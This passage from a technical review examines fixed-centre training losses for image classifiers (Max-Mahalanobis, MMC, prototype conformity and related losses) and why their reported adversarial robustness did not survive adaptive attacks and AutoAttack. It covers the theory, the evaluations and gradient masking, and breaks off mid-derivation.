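In *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, Pang, Du and Zhu (2018) had already tried calculating the best possible class centres before training and keeping them fixed, whereas center loss moves them during training. They also gave a theorem, which the losses from face recognition lacked, linking the distance between classes to the size of the perturbation an attacker needs. The theorem is correct, but it describes perturbations of the features, not of the input. An older result about input perturbations shows why the difference matters.

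### A limit set by the data

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, studied problems with two classes and asked how far, on average, an attacker must move an input to change the decision. For a linear classifier this is simple geometry. If the classifier computes wᵀx and decides by its sign, the boundary is a flat surface, and an input x lies at a distance |wᵀx|/‖w‖ from it. Suppose that the classes are equally common and the classifier makes no mistakes. Then wᵀx is positive throughout the first class and negative throughout the second, so the average distance is

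½ wᵀ(μ₁ − μ₂)/‖w‖ ≤ ½ ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖.

The inequality holds because two points never look further apart along one direction than they really are. Mistakes can put the boundary further from the data, so the full bound on the average distance ρ has a second term,

ρ ≤ ½ ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ + 2MR,

where R is the error rate and no input is longer than M.

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are averages of raw inputs, so no training loss can change them. Fawzi and colleagues rescaled images to length 1 and found that half the distance between the means was 0.14 for handwritten fours and fives, and 0.06 for CIFAR-10 aeroplanes and cars. Linear support vector machines trained on these tasks tolerated average changes of only 0.08 and 0.04, respectively. Random changes were far less dangerous. On the digits, a random perturbation of length 0.97 changed the decision at most 1% of the time. The bound is loose on the photographs because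 the classifier got 14.5% of its training images wrong, which makes the error term alone 0.29.

A nonlinear classifier can avoid this limit. In one example, every image contains a single vertical or horizontal line, and the images with vertical lines are slightly brighter. A linear classifier can separate the classes only by brightness, so a tiny change in brightness can make it misclassify an image. For images of 2 × 2 pixels with a brightness shift of 0.05 up or down, the best linear classifier tolerates a change of 0.1. A classifier that multiplies pairs of pixels can detect the direction of the line, and it tolerates a change of 0.71 no matter how small the brightness shift is.

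Deep networks are nonlinear, so the distance between input means does not limit their robustness, but a weaker limit still applies. If a classifier labels every training image correctly, changing one of these images into the nearest training image of another class must change the decision. The smallest successful perturbation is therefore no larger than the distance between the two images. Fawzi and colleagues measured this distance for comparison, and it averaged 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. A training loss can bring a network's robustness closer to these values but can't raise them.

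### Normally distributed classes

A deep network usually ends in a linear classifier that acts on features, and training determines where the class means of those features lie. Pang, Du and Zhu asked where these means should be placed.

They came to the question through a 1975 result by the statistician Bradley Efron, who compared Fisher's method with logistic regression, the two-class version of a softmax output. When both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, logistic regression needs more training examples to reach a given error rate. The disadvantage grows with the Mahalanobis distance between the classes,

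Δ = √( (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) ).

By Efron's formula, logistic regression needs about three times as many examples as LDA at Δ = 4, if the classes are equally common and each example has many measurements. The formula doesn't cover adversarial attacks, but it suggests that a network whose features follow the distributions LDA assumes could be useful. Pang and colleagues analysed how hard such a network would be to attack.

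A linear change of coordinates turns Σ into the identity matrix. Each class then becomes a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and Δ becomes the ordinary distance between the means. If the classes are equally common, the boundary from linear discriminant analysis (LDA) lies halfway between the two means. Only an example's position along the line joining the means affects its distance from this boundary, and that position, measured from the boundary, has a normal distribution with mean Δ/2 and standard deviation 1. The average distance d to the boundary is therefore

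E[d] = √(2/π) · e^(−Δ²/8) + (Δ/2) · [1 − 2Φ(−Δ/2)],

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The formula gives 1.17 at Δ = 2, 2.02 at Δ = 4 and 5.00 at Δ = 10. For well-separated classes the average is almost exactly Δ/2, the most that the Fawzi bound allows a classifier without errors. For overlapping classes it flatters the classifier. At Δ = 0 the classes coincide and LDA can only guess, yet the formula gives 0.80, because the average includes misclassified examples and their distance from the boundary.

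### Where to put the centres

With more than two classes, Pang and colleagues measure a classifier's robustness as half the smallest distance between any two class means. Moving all the means outwards would increase this measure without limit, so they fix the largest squared length of any mean at C and look for the arrangement that maximises the smallest distance.

The proof is short. The smallest squared distance between two means can't exceed the average over all pairs. If the L means sum to zero, this average is 2/(L − 1) times the sum of their squared lengths, and that sum is at most LC. The smallest distance is therefore at most √(2LC/(L − 1)), and half of it is at most

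√( LC / (2(L − 1)) ).

Equality holds only when every mean has the maximum length √C and all pairs of means are equally far apart, which is the simplex arrangement. Pang and colleagues use the name Max-Mahalanobis distribution for the model that has a spherical normal distribution centred on each of these means.

For ten classes and C = 100, the bound is √(1000/18), or about 7.45. The centres lie about 14.9 apart, separated by angles of 96.4° as seen from the origin. The number of classes matters little, since two centres at the same distance from the origin can be 20 apart and a hundred can still be 14.2 apart. The exact arrangement doesn't matter much either. Ten centres at right angles to one another would be 14.1 apart, only about 5% closer than the optimum.

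The algorithm first builds centres of length 1 in a simplex arrangement, where any two have inner product −1/(L − 1). The first centre is (1, 0, 0, …). For each later centre i, the algorithm fills in the coordinates from left to right. It chooses each coordinate j < i so that the inner product with centre j is −1/(L − 1), then sets coordinate i so that the length is 1 and leaves the rest at zero. Finally, it multiplies every centre by √C.

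With three classes and C = 100, the first centre starts at (1, 0). The second must have unit length and an inner product of −½ with the first, so its coordinates are −0.5 and √(1 − 0.25) = 0.866. The third must have an inner product of −½ with both, which puts it at (−0.5, −0.866). Multiplying by √C = 10 gives the centres (10, 0), (−5, 8.66) and (−5, −8.66), which form an equilateral triangle with sides of 17.3.

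The construction needs at least L − 1 feature dimensions, which is rarely a problem with ten classes. Rotating the centres or changing which class gets which corner makes no difference, so cats are meant to be as far from dogs as from trucks. The trained network did not fully achieve this, as cats and dogs were still neighbours in a two-dimensional map of the features of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

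### The training loss

Given the centres, Bayes' theorem turns the normal model into class probabilities. With equally common classes, the loss for an example x of class y is

L = −log [ exp(−½‖φ(x) − μ_y‖²) / Σ_k exp(−½‖φ(x) − μ_k‖²) ].

Training adjusts only the network that computes φ. This looks like a rule that pulls features towards their own centre, as center loss does, but it isn't one. Expanding the squares gives a term ‖φ(x)‖² in every exponent, which cancels, and the squared lengths of the centres cancel too because they are all equal. What remains is

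L = −log [ exp(φ(x)ᵀμ_y) / Σ_k exp(φ(x)ᵀμ_k) ].

This is ordinary cross-entropy with the output layer's weights frozen at the centres. Pang and colleagues, from the same research group, explained this in 2019 and noted that the loss does not control how densely the features gather around a centre.

The loss only weakly controls how close a feature vector gets to its class centre. With ten classes and C = 100, a vector only a tenth of the way from the origin to its centre already scores 11.1 points higher for the correct class than for any other, and its loss is about 0.00013. Training barely pushes the vector any further, yet it lies 0.75 from the nearest boundary, compared with 7.45 in the theorem. The loss also isn't lowest at the centre, since a vector twice as far from the origin in the same direction has a lower loss.

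In the 2018 derivation, the full objective for matching the features z to the Max-Mahalanobis distribution is the average of −log P(y|z) − log P(z). Minimising the second term, −log P(z), would have pulled the features towards the class centres, where the distribution is dense. Pang and colleagues removed this term by assuming, to keep the problem tractable, that the features already follow the distribution overall. They added that any mismatch would not affect performance in practice.

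The trained network's features, however, are far from satisfying the theorem's assumption, even without an attack. If the features of each class formed a round cloud with standard deviation 1 around centres 14.9 apart, fewer than one test example in a trillion would fall on the wrong side of a boundary. The network misclassified 8.04% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

The bound also grows with √C, but Pang and colleagues found that if C is too large, the network's weights tend to grow sharply during training and the network overfits. If C is too small, the clouds overlap and clean accuracy suffers. In their cross-validation on the CIFAR-10 training images, C = 100 gave the lowest error.

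Even without overfitting, a larger C may not make the network more robust, because the network can meet the new targets just by scaling up its features, which leaves the protected radius d/(2K) unchanged. A large C also encourages gradient masking. At C = 100, a feature vector at its own class centre gives the correct class a logit 111 higher than any other, which is enough to make the cross-entropy gradient vanish.

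### From the features to the image

Pang and colleagues acknowledge that raw images are unlikely to follow a mixture of normal distributions, so they apply the theorem to features. They write that the network has the best robustness in feature space, which "further results in better robustness in the input space", but they give no argument for this step from features back to images.

The argument would need a limit on the Lipschitz constant K, which the loss does not impose. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows changes with an L2 size of up to 1.74, so K would have to be 4.3 or less for a feature radius of 7.45 to cover them all.

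*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) has a similar starting point and includes the missing step. The method fits a normal distribution to each class in the feature space of a pretrained image encoder and classifies by the best-fitting one. It calculates how far a feature vector can move before the decision changes, then divides that distance by the encoder's Lipschitz constant near the image. If all classes share the identity covariance, the distance in feature space is the distance to the halfway surface, as in the 2018 theorem. The method also allows for features that only roughly follow the model. If the true feature distribution differs from the fitted one by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε, the share of images with a guarantee falls by at most √(ε/2), so a divergence of 0.02 would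 reduce it by at most 10 percentage points.

On CIFAR-10, their classifier gets 90.14% of clean images right. It classifies 84.5% of test images correctly with a guarantee against every perturbation of L2 size up to 0.25, and this share falls to 78.2% at 0.5 and 40.5% at 1.0. The class structure may not deserve all the credit, because the encoder had already been adversarially fine-tuned before Emmanouilidis and colleagues adapted it. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of their local Lipschitz constant estimate, which comes from CLEVER, a sampling method that gives no proven upper bound.

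### The 2018 experiments

Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-32, a standard 32-layer image network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, once with an ordinary softmax output and once with the fixed centres. Clean error on MNIST was 0.35% with the centres and 0.38% without. On CIFAR-10, the centres raised it from 7.13% to 8.04%.

They then ran four white-box attacks. FGSM changes the image in a single step, while the basic iterative method (BIM) divides the same budget into many small steps. The iterative least-likely class method (ILCM) works like BIM but steers the image towards the class the network considers least likely. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes only a few influential pixels. Pixel values spanned a range of width 1, so the budgets of 0.04, 0.12 and 0.20 correspond to about 10, 31 and 51 levels on the 0–255 scale. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with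 the ordinary network first and the Max-Mahalanobis network second.

| Budget | FGSM | BIM | ILCM | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 20.0 / 91.3 | 5.5 / 91.2 | 0.2 / 70.0 | 65.6 / 91.2 |
| 0.12 | 10.2 / 90.7 | 4.1 / 90.1 | 0.3 / 42.5 | 20.5 / 91.1 |
| 0.20 | 10.7 / 89.5 | 4.2 / 89.7 | 0.6 / 31.2 | 11.5 / 91.8 |

Taken at face value, these results mean that a network trained only on clean images is almost immune to a 51-step change in every colour value, far above the roughly 13 steps at which Pang and colleagues say people usually start to notice the noise. Adversarially trained versions of the ordinary network did much worse in most of the comparisons. At a budget of 0.04, none got above 7.0% under BIM. But Pang and colleagues generated the adversarial examples only once, against the finished network, and then fine-tuned on them. Adversarial training is effective because the network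 is attacked repeatedly as it learns, which they did not do.

The ILCM results in the table are a reason to distrust the BIM results. Any image that ILCM pushes into the least likely class also meets BIM's easier goal of causing any misclassification. At a budget of 0.12, the network's accuracy was 42.5% under ILCM, so its true robust accuracy can't be higher than that. Its accuracy under BIM was 90.1% at the same budget, so BIM missed perturbations that existed.

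The likely cause is the gradient masking by scale that Croce and Hein describe. It weakens attacks like BIM, which raise the loss of the correct class y, when the network is nearly certain of y. ILCM instead lowers the loss of a wrong class t. Its gradient keeps a usable direction because its factors p_t − 1 and p_y are then close to −1 and 1. Score gaps large enough to cause this masking occur in such networks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports a top score near 0 and the others near −200 in a closely related network, which scores each class by the distance to its centre. The group's code, *Max Mahalanobis Training*, runs its attacks through a library that uses cross-entropy by default, and using a different objective requires editing the library by hand.

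In 2018 Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of gradient masking, which *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) uses to check a different defence. Two of them apply to the Max-Mahalanobis network. One-step attacks should not beat iterative ones, but FGSM did about as well as BIM throughout and slightly better at a budget of 0.20. A larger budget should also make an attack more successful. For the defence in the 2021 paper, accuracy under PGD fell from 44.83% at 8/255 to 8.12% at 64/255. For the Max-Mahalanobis network, a budget five times larger reduced accuracy under BIM by only 1.5 points, and accuracy under JSMA rose slightly.

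The Carlini–Wagner attack avoids the problem because it works with the scores before the softmax. Pang and colleagues ran it with up to 10,000 steps for each setting of its trade-off constant, and it fooled both networks on nearly every image, though it needed larger perturbations for the Max-Mahalanobis network. The average root-mean-square change on the 0–255 scale was 2.80 for the Max-Mahalanobis network and 0.67 for the ordinary one on CIFAR-10, and 16.32 and 8.56 on MNIST. The attack therefore typically needed to change each colour value by only about three levels to fool the Max-Mahalanobis network on CIFAR-10, while BIM could change every value by ten levels and still failed on nearly all of the images. The two measures of size are different, so this is not a strict contradiction, but it is hard to reconcile with real robustness at a budget of 0.04.

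Pang and colleagues also noticed that 1% to 5% of the Carlini–Wagner perturbations against their network resembled the object in the picture, compared with fewer than 0.1% for the ordinary network. They took this as a sign that the network had learned more robust features, which may be right, though most of the perturbations still looked like random noise. The clearest success was on 20 versions of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes and no attacks, where the fixed centres gave higher accuracy almost every time. Efron's theory also favours LDA when class sizes are unequal.

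### The retest

In the 2019 retest that included center loss, Pang and colleagues also trained a new network on CIFAR-10 with the Max-Mahalanobis loss and ran the same PGD attacks on it. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Max-Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9 | 92.4 |
| PGD, 10 steps, untargeted, ε = 8/255 | 3.7 | 16.5 |
| PGD, 50 steps, untargeted, ε = 8/255 | 3.6 | 9.7 |
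| PGD, 10 or 50 steps, targeted, ε = 8/255 | under 1 | under 1 |
| PGD, 50 steps, untargeted, ε = 16/255 | 2.6 | 5.5 |

In 2018 the network had kept 91.2% accuracy at a budget of about 10/255. In the retest it kept 9.7% at a smaller budget, and less than 1% when the attack aimed at a particular wrong class. The targeted result is again the one that matters. It also fits the vanishing-gradient explanation, since PGD, like BIM and ILCM, did far better with a target. The network's advantage over cross-entropy in the untargeted rows therefore probably reflects a less effective attack rather than greater robustness. An ordinary cross-entropy network adversarially trained with untargeted PGD kept 53.9% in the 50-step untargeted test, though its clean accuracy fell to 80.9%.

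The Max-Mahalanobis network's advantage under the Carlini–Wagner attack shrank as well. The attack now needed an average L2 perturbation of 0.10 against this network and 0.07 against the ordinary one, a ratio of 1.4, compared with 4.2 in 2018. The change of optimiser, from Adam in 2018 to momentum gradient descent, might account for part of the difference. CIFAR-100 gave the same pattern as CIFAR-10. Under ten-step untargeted PGD, the Max-Mahalanobis network's accuracy was 13.9% and the ordinary network's was 8.0%, while under the targeted version both were below 1%.

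The 0.10 also quantifies the gap in the theory. If the features had sat on their centres, the attacker would have had to move them at least 7.45 units. Doing this with an input change of 0.10 requires a K of about 75 or more, roughly 17 times the 4.3 that would have protected the images at 8/255. If the features sat much closer to the boundaries, K could be smaller, but then the network never had the separation that the theorem describes. The retest does not show which happened, and it may have been some of both. Pang and colleagues thought the features were too close to the boundaries because the softmax form of the loss leaves them spread thinly through the space. They therefore kept the simplex centres and replaced the loss with the squared distance to the correct centre.

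## Max-Mahalanobis center loss and the attack that defeated it

Pang and colleagues called the new loss the Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss. For an example of class y with features z, it is

L = ½ ‖z − μ*_y‖²,

where μ*_y is the class's corner of the simplex arrangement, fixed before training at a distance of 10 from the origin. This is center loss with centres that never move, so the features cannot collapse to zero and the loss does not need cross-entropy to keep the classes apart. The trained network assigns an image to the class with the nearest centre.

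### Why dense features were supposed to help

Pang and colleagues based their argument for the loss on a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues, who showed that learning a robust classifier can take far more training examples than learning an accurate one. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but even without more images, a loss can influence where the network places their features. If the features of a class crowd into a small region, each example has many neighbours there, perhaps enough for the network to learn reliable predictions within that region.

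Cross-entropy does not pack features close together. It depends only on differences between class scores, so points with the same loss lie roughly on flat surfaces parallel to the boundary with the highest-scoring wrong class, and features can spread along these surfaces without raising the loss. The loss also keeps falling as features move outward, although normalisation layers limit this drift in practice. For example, the softmax loss of 2018 is close to zero for a feature vector a tenth of the way from the origin to its class centre, and even lower for one twice as far out as the centre. The MMC loss is 40.5 for the first vector and 50 for the second, and it pulls both towards the centre, where it is zero.

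Pang and colleagues define the sample density near a point as the number of training features in a small region around it, divided by the volume of that region. For the region they take a thin shell of points with nearly the same loss C. Under the MMC loss, this shell surrounds the class centre at a radius of √(2C), and the density is

SD(z) ∝ N_k · p_k(C) / C^((d−1)/2).

Here N_k is the number of training examples in class k, p_k(C) is the relative frequency of the loss value C among them, and d is the number of feature dimensions. The numerator counts the examples in the shell, and the denominator grows with the size of the sphere on which they lie. Halving the radius cuts C to a quarter. If p_k stays the same, the density then rises by a factor of 2^(d−1), or about 9 × 10¹⁸ with 64 features. (The proof multiplies the sphere's area by the change in loss instead of the shell's thickness.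 The exponent should be (d − 2)/2, which makes little difference when d is large.)

Pang and colleagues derive a similar formula for softmax losses, but it counts only the examples of a class that have the same highest-scoring wrong class. On CIFAR-10 that is about 500 examples on average, compared with 5,000 for the MMC loss. On ImageNet, with about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, the average is between one and two, compared with about 1,300.

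The argument is weak where it infers robustness from density. The formula describes where the features of clean training images lie, and nothing in the loss keeps the features of a perturbed image in the same region. Packing the features more tightly also adds no new images. When an attacker alters a few pixels of a cat photograph, the distance its features move depends on the network's Lipschitz constant K, which does not appear in the formula.

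The Max-Mahalanobis center loss for an example does not depend on the other classes. A class's features would cluster just as densely if its centre were right beside another class's centre, so any benefit from separation has to come from the choice of centres.

### Simplex centres against random ones

To test how much this choice matters, Pang and colleagues trained a second network with the same loss but with centres drawn at random from the sphere of radius 10. Both networks were ResNet-32s trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images. The table compares their accuracies, in per cent, with those of an ordinary network and of the 2018 method, which combines simplex centres with softmax.

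| Attack | Cross-entropy | Simplex centres, softmax | Random centres, MMC loss | Simplex centres, MMC loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.3 | 92.7 |
| PGD, 10 steps, untargeted, ε = 8/255 | 3.7 | 16.5 | 29.2 | 36.0 |
| PGD, 50 steps, untargeted, ε = 8/255 | 3.6 | 9.7 | 18.4 | 24.8 |
| PGD, 50 steps, targeted, ε = 8/255 | 1 or less | 1 or less | 20.9 | 26.6 |
| PGD, 50 steps, untargeted, ε = 16/255 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 11.6 | 17.5 |
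| PGD, 50 steps, targeted, ε = 16/255 | 1 or less | 1 or less | 8.6 | 13.4 |

Under the 50-step untargeted attack at 8/255, replacing softmax with squared distance while keeping the simplex centres raised accuracy from 9.7% to 24.8%. Replacing random centres with simplex centres raised it only from 18.4% to 24.8%. Pang and colleagues concluded that high density alone gives much of the benefit and that the best placement of the centres adds to it.

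The comparison is a weaker test of distance than it seems, because random centres are also far apart. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles. With 64 features, ten random centres of length 10 would typically lie about 14.1 apart, and the closest pair about 12 apart, compared with 14.9 for every pair in the simplex, which is the best arrangement. A stronger test would have moved the centres much closer together or much further apart, but Pang and colleagues kept the length of 10 from the 2018 cross-validation. They suspected that equal spacing is wrong for data such as CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five, and proposed placing related classes closer together, but left the experiments to future work.

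A deeper network, ResNet-110, did better still, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 31.4% accuracy under the 50-step untargeted attack, compared with 2.9% under attack for a ResNet-110 trained with cross-entropy. Adversarial training also benefits from larger networks, so Pang and colleagues took the improvement as a sign that their loss provides real robustness.

The paper's own tables gave reasons for doubt. At 16/255, the 50-step targeted attack left 13.4% accuracy and the untargeted one 17.5%, so the untargeted attack had missed perturbations that existed, as BIM and ILCM had in 2018. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average L2 perturbation of only 0.17 to change the class, compared with 0.07 against cross-entropy. Spread evenly over an image, a perturbation of 0.17 would change each colour value by less than one step on the 0–255 scale, while the PGD attacks were allowed eight.

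To address the worry about gradient masking, Pang and colleagues used SPSA, which estimates the gradient from random copies of the input instead of computing it directly. As they raised the number of copies, accuracy fell towards the level PGD had reached, which they took as evidence that gradient masking had not weakened PGD. But both attacks follow the gradient of some objective, so both fail if that objective is a poor guide to misclassification.

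### The direct attack

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues broke all thirteen published defences they examined. They chose the MMC loss to represent defences that replace cross-entropy in training, and expected it to be a strong candidate because it improved on an earlier defence. For any such defence, they first guess that attacks based on cross-entropy will not suit the new network.

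They first examined the network's scores. The score for class i is minus the squared distance between the features and centre i. The highest score tended to be near 0 and the others near −200, as expected for a well-trained network. Two simplex centres of length 10 lie 14.9 apart, so a feature vector exactly on its own centre scores 0 for its class and −14.9², or about −222, for every other. The features had gathered around their centres much as Pang and colleagues intended.

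The same scores severely weaken an attack that uses cross-entropy, because its gradient vanishes at gaps this large. Defensive distillation had produced similar scores, and dividing them by a large constant was enough to break that defense. Here the division lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues still found the drop worrying, since rescaling the scores should not make an attack more effective.

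The positions of the centres may explain why rescaling was not enough. After division by a large constant, all classes have similar probabilities, so an untargeted attack on cross-entropy pushes the features away from their own centre and towards the origin, which is the average of all the centres. A feature vector that starts on its centre must move 10 units in that direction before the class changes, but the boundary with any other class is only 7.45 units away.

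Tramèr and colleagues therefore dropped cross-entropy and minimised the squared distance to the centre of a wrong class, ‖z − μ*_i‖². They repeated this for each wrong class and counted the image as misclassified if any attempt succeeded. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at ε = 0.031, almost exactly the 8/255 limit used in the original tests.

This result is more informative than the failure of the 2018 network because the features here had reached their centres, which the 2018 network's may never have done. If the features of the attacked images started on their centres, an average input change of 0.17 moved them at least 7.45 units. K must then be at least 44 in places, about ten times the 4.3 that would have protected every image at 8/255.

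### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein tested the ResNet-110 version, for which Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4%. The table gives its accuracy under each attack at 8/255. Croce and Hein separately ran the untargeted version of the rescaled objective, which is not part of AutoAttack.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93.52% |
| Improved PGD on cross-entropy | 89.48% |
| Improved PGD on the rescaled objective, untargeted | 0.49% |
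| Improved PGD on the rescaled objective, nine target classes | 0.00% |
| FAB, nine target classes | 0.00% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% |
| AutoAttack (all four standard attacks) | 0.00% |

The second and third rows use the same search algorithm and budget and differ mainly in the objective, although the untargeted run on the rescaled objective also had five random restarts. Changing the objective reduced accuracy from 89.48% to 0.49%. The 89.48% therefore reflects the failure of the attack rather than the network's resistance. It is the largest such failure of the cross-entropy attack among the 49 models without random components that Croce and Hein tested.

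Square Attack's result is a second sign of gradient masking. Square Attack should do worse than the cross-entropy attack, which has full access to the weights, but it left accuracy almost 54 points lower. On its own, it would have seemed to confirm the published result, because it left 35.82% of images correctly classified, more than the 31.4% in the original paper.

### Did the original tests include adaptive attacks?

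Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the MMC paper did not analyse adaptive attacks and that its evaluation used standard attacks on cross-entropy. The first statement does not match the paper. Pang and colleagues describe adaptive attacks in a section and an appendix, and state that all their MMC results come from these attacks. They also plot the paths of two attacked MNIST images through a two-dimensional feature space, where adaptive PGD moves the features much more efficiently than standard PGD.

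Their untargeted version of PGD pushes features away from their own class centre. This objective is flawed because the distance can grow without the class changing. For example, a feature vector that starts at its centre, at length 10, and moves straight outward to length 20 ends up 10 units from the centre but still belongs to the same class. Tramèr and colleagues warn against objectives of this kind in general, because even maximizing them perfectly may not cause a misclassification.

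The targeted version's result is harder to explain. This version pulls features towards the centre of a chosen wrong class, the same objective that later broke the defence, yet Pang and colleagues reported 26.6% accuracy while Tramèr and colleagues found less than 0.5%. Trying every wrong class instead of one probably explains part of the difference, but is unlikely to explain all of it, because Croce and Hein reduced the deeper network's accuracy to 0.49% with a single untargeted objective.

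The published code leaves room for a mistake, because the instructions in *Max Mahalanobis Training* tell users to replace the attack library's cross-entropy by hand, and anyone who forgets runs the standard attack. The example replacement is the squared distance to the image's own centre. However, cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy in Croce and Hein's test, far above the 31.4% that Pang and colleagues reported for the same architecture, which suggests that their attack was more effective. These figures are not enough to identify the attack behind the published results. Either way, the attacks were too weak, which was common. Almost all of the thirteen defences came with some adaptive evaluation, but none of these evaluations was sufficient. Tramèr and colleagues offered their code to the designers of every defence, and every group acknowledged that the attacks worked except one, which did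 not reply.

### Later losses with fixed centres

Ali, Migliorati and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss for accurate, adversarially robust deep classifier training*, extended a loss they had first presented in 2020. The network produces one number per class. For class i, the target is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 around the point that has 70 in position i and zero elsewhere. These points form a simplex with corners 99 units apart. As in Deep LDA, the loss depends on the statistics of a whole batch. If the examples of class i in the batch have mean m_i and covariance matrix S_i, and there are D classes, the main term is

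L_i = tr(S_i) − log|S_i| − D + ‖t_i − m_i‖²,

where t_i is the target point, tr(S_i) is the sum of the variances and |S_i| is the determinant. The first three terms together are zero when S_i is the identity matrix, and the last is zero when the mean is on target. A smaller term discourages heavy tails, meaning stray examples far from the mean. Without it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 fell from 82.97% to 79.33%.

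With a larger network, the loss made the average distance between CIFAR-10 examples of different classes 9.21 times the distance between examples of the same class, compared with 2.71 times under cross-entropy. Ali and colleagues reported about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at budgets of 0.04 and above. They measure the budget relative to an image's largest pixel value, so 0.04 is about 10/255 for an image with at least one fully bright value. By comparison, the best network in Croce and Hein's 2020 survey, which used adversarial training and extra data, kept 59.53% accuracy at 8/255.

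The 85% figure comes from an attack of only five steps. That is very few, since the MMC network's accuracy had fallen from 36.0% at 10 steps to 24.8% at 50. Ali and colleagues also describe an attacker who maximises the loss over a batch of 100 images, which is easier to resist than one who looks for the worst perturbation of each image.

The paper's SPSA test contradicts its PGD result. At a budget of only 0.02, SPSA reduced accuracy to about 57%, compared with about 20% for cross-entropy. An attacker who can break an image with a budget of 0.02 can also break it with 0.04. If both tests used the same network, its robust accuracy at 0.04 is therefore at most about 57%, and PGD overstated it by at least about 28 points. This again points to gradient masking. The paper's targeted attack takes only five steps towards one wrong class per image. The paper reports no AutoAttack result, although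 AutoAttack had appeared three years earlier, and it cites the MMC loss without mentioning that it had been broken.

Serban, Poll and Visser (2021), in *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness*, did know about the failure and cited it. They place the class centres with gradient descent, which pushes the centres apart for 100 rounds before training starts, and then train a ResNet-18 with the loss

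L = (1 − d(f(x), p_y))²,

where f(x) is the network's output and p_y is the centre of the correct class. They call d a distance, but then the loss would be lowest one unit away from the centre. The formula makes more sense if d is a similarity, such as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

On CIFAR-10, the network classified 92.0% of clean images correctly, 51.3% under 20-step PGD at 8/255 and 48.4% under 100 steps. An ordinary network got 93.7% on clean images and 0% under attack. Serban and colleagues trained their network without adversarial images, yet its 51.3% was higher than the 45.8% they list for Madry's adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, their network got 71.7% on clean images, 20.5% under 20 steps and 20.0% under 100 steps.

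Robust accuracy varied more with the training settings than clean accuracy did. With 100 output numbers, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 39.9% after 50 passes through the training data to 48.7% after 100. With 200 output numbers, it fell from 40.7% to 38.7%. Clean accuracy stayed between 89.5% and 91.1% in all four cases. Doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 left more than 60% of the robust accuracy intact. Serban and colleagues presented this slow decline as an advantage, but the 2018 results also make it a reason for suspicion.

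To rule out gradient masking, they built perturbations on an ordinary network and tested them on their own, which classified 72.5% of the images correctly. This attack was weaker than PGD on their network, so they concluded that its gradients were not masked. But SPSA was also weaker than PGD on the MMC network, whose robust accuracy was still close to zero. The paper reports neither AutoAttack results nor the attack that defeated the MMC loss, which minimises the distance to each wrong centre in turn. Its 51.3% is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, and the true value could be far lower.

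The benefits that do not depend on the strength of an attack are more certain. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the MMC loss nearly matched the clean accuracy of those trained with cross-entropy, and they trained faster. When Pang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the pixels, accuracy was 69.3% with the MMC loss and 52.0% with cross-entropy. After random rotations of up to 30 degrees, it was 87.2% with the MMC loss and 83.5% with cross-entropy. Ali and colleagues' loss slightly improved clean accuracy, from 95.78% to 96.19% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.30% to 76.53% on CIFAR-100.

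## Prototype conformity loss: separating classes at several layers

The Max-Mahalanobis losses arrange only the features of a network's last inner layer. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, applied a similar loss at several layers. They argued that adversarial perturbations succeed mainly because classes lie close together in feature space, so a small perturbation can move an image's features across a boundary. They supported the defence with a theoretical guarantee, three checks for gradient masking and an attack on their own loss. The network passed the checks and withstood the attack, but AutoAttack later cut its accuracy to 0.28%.

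### The loss, term by term

Mustafa and colleagues call a class centre a prototype. The network learns one prototype w_j for each of the k classes, and an example of class y with features f contributes the loss

L_PC = ‖f − w_y‖ − (1/(k−1)) Σ_(j≠y) ( ‖f − w_j‖ + ‖w_y − w_j‖ ).

The term ‖f − w_y‖ pulls the features towards their own prototype, much as center loss does. The term −‖f − w_j‖ pushes them away from the prototype of class j, and −‖w_y − w_j‖ pushes the two prototypes apart. Dividing by k − 1 averages the pushes, so that with ten classes the pushes from the other nine do not overwhelm the pull. Training minimises this loss together with cross-entropy.

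If two classes on a line have prototypes at 0 and 4, an example of the first class at 1 has a loss of 1 − 3 − 4 = −6. Moving the example onto its prototype lowers the loss to 0 − 4 − 4 = −8. Moving it past the prototype to −1 also gives 1 − 5 − 4 = −8, so the loss pulls examples toward their prototype only from the side where the other class's prototype lies.

The same group published a longer journal version, *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense*, in which they squared all the distances. This changes the loss more than it seems to. The gradient they give for the features is

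2 ( f − w_y − (1/(k−1)) Σ_(j≠y) (f − w_j) ).

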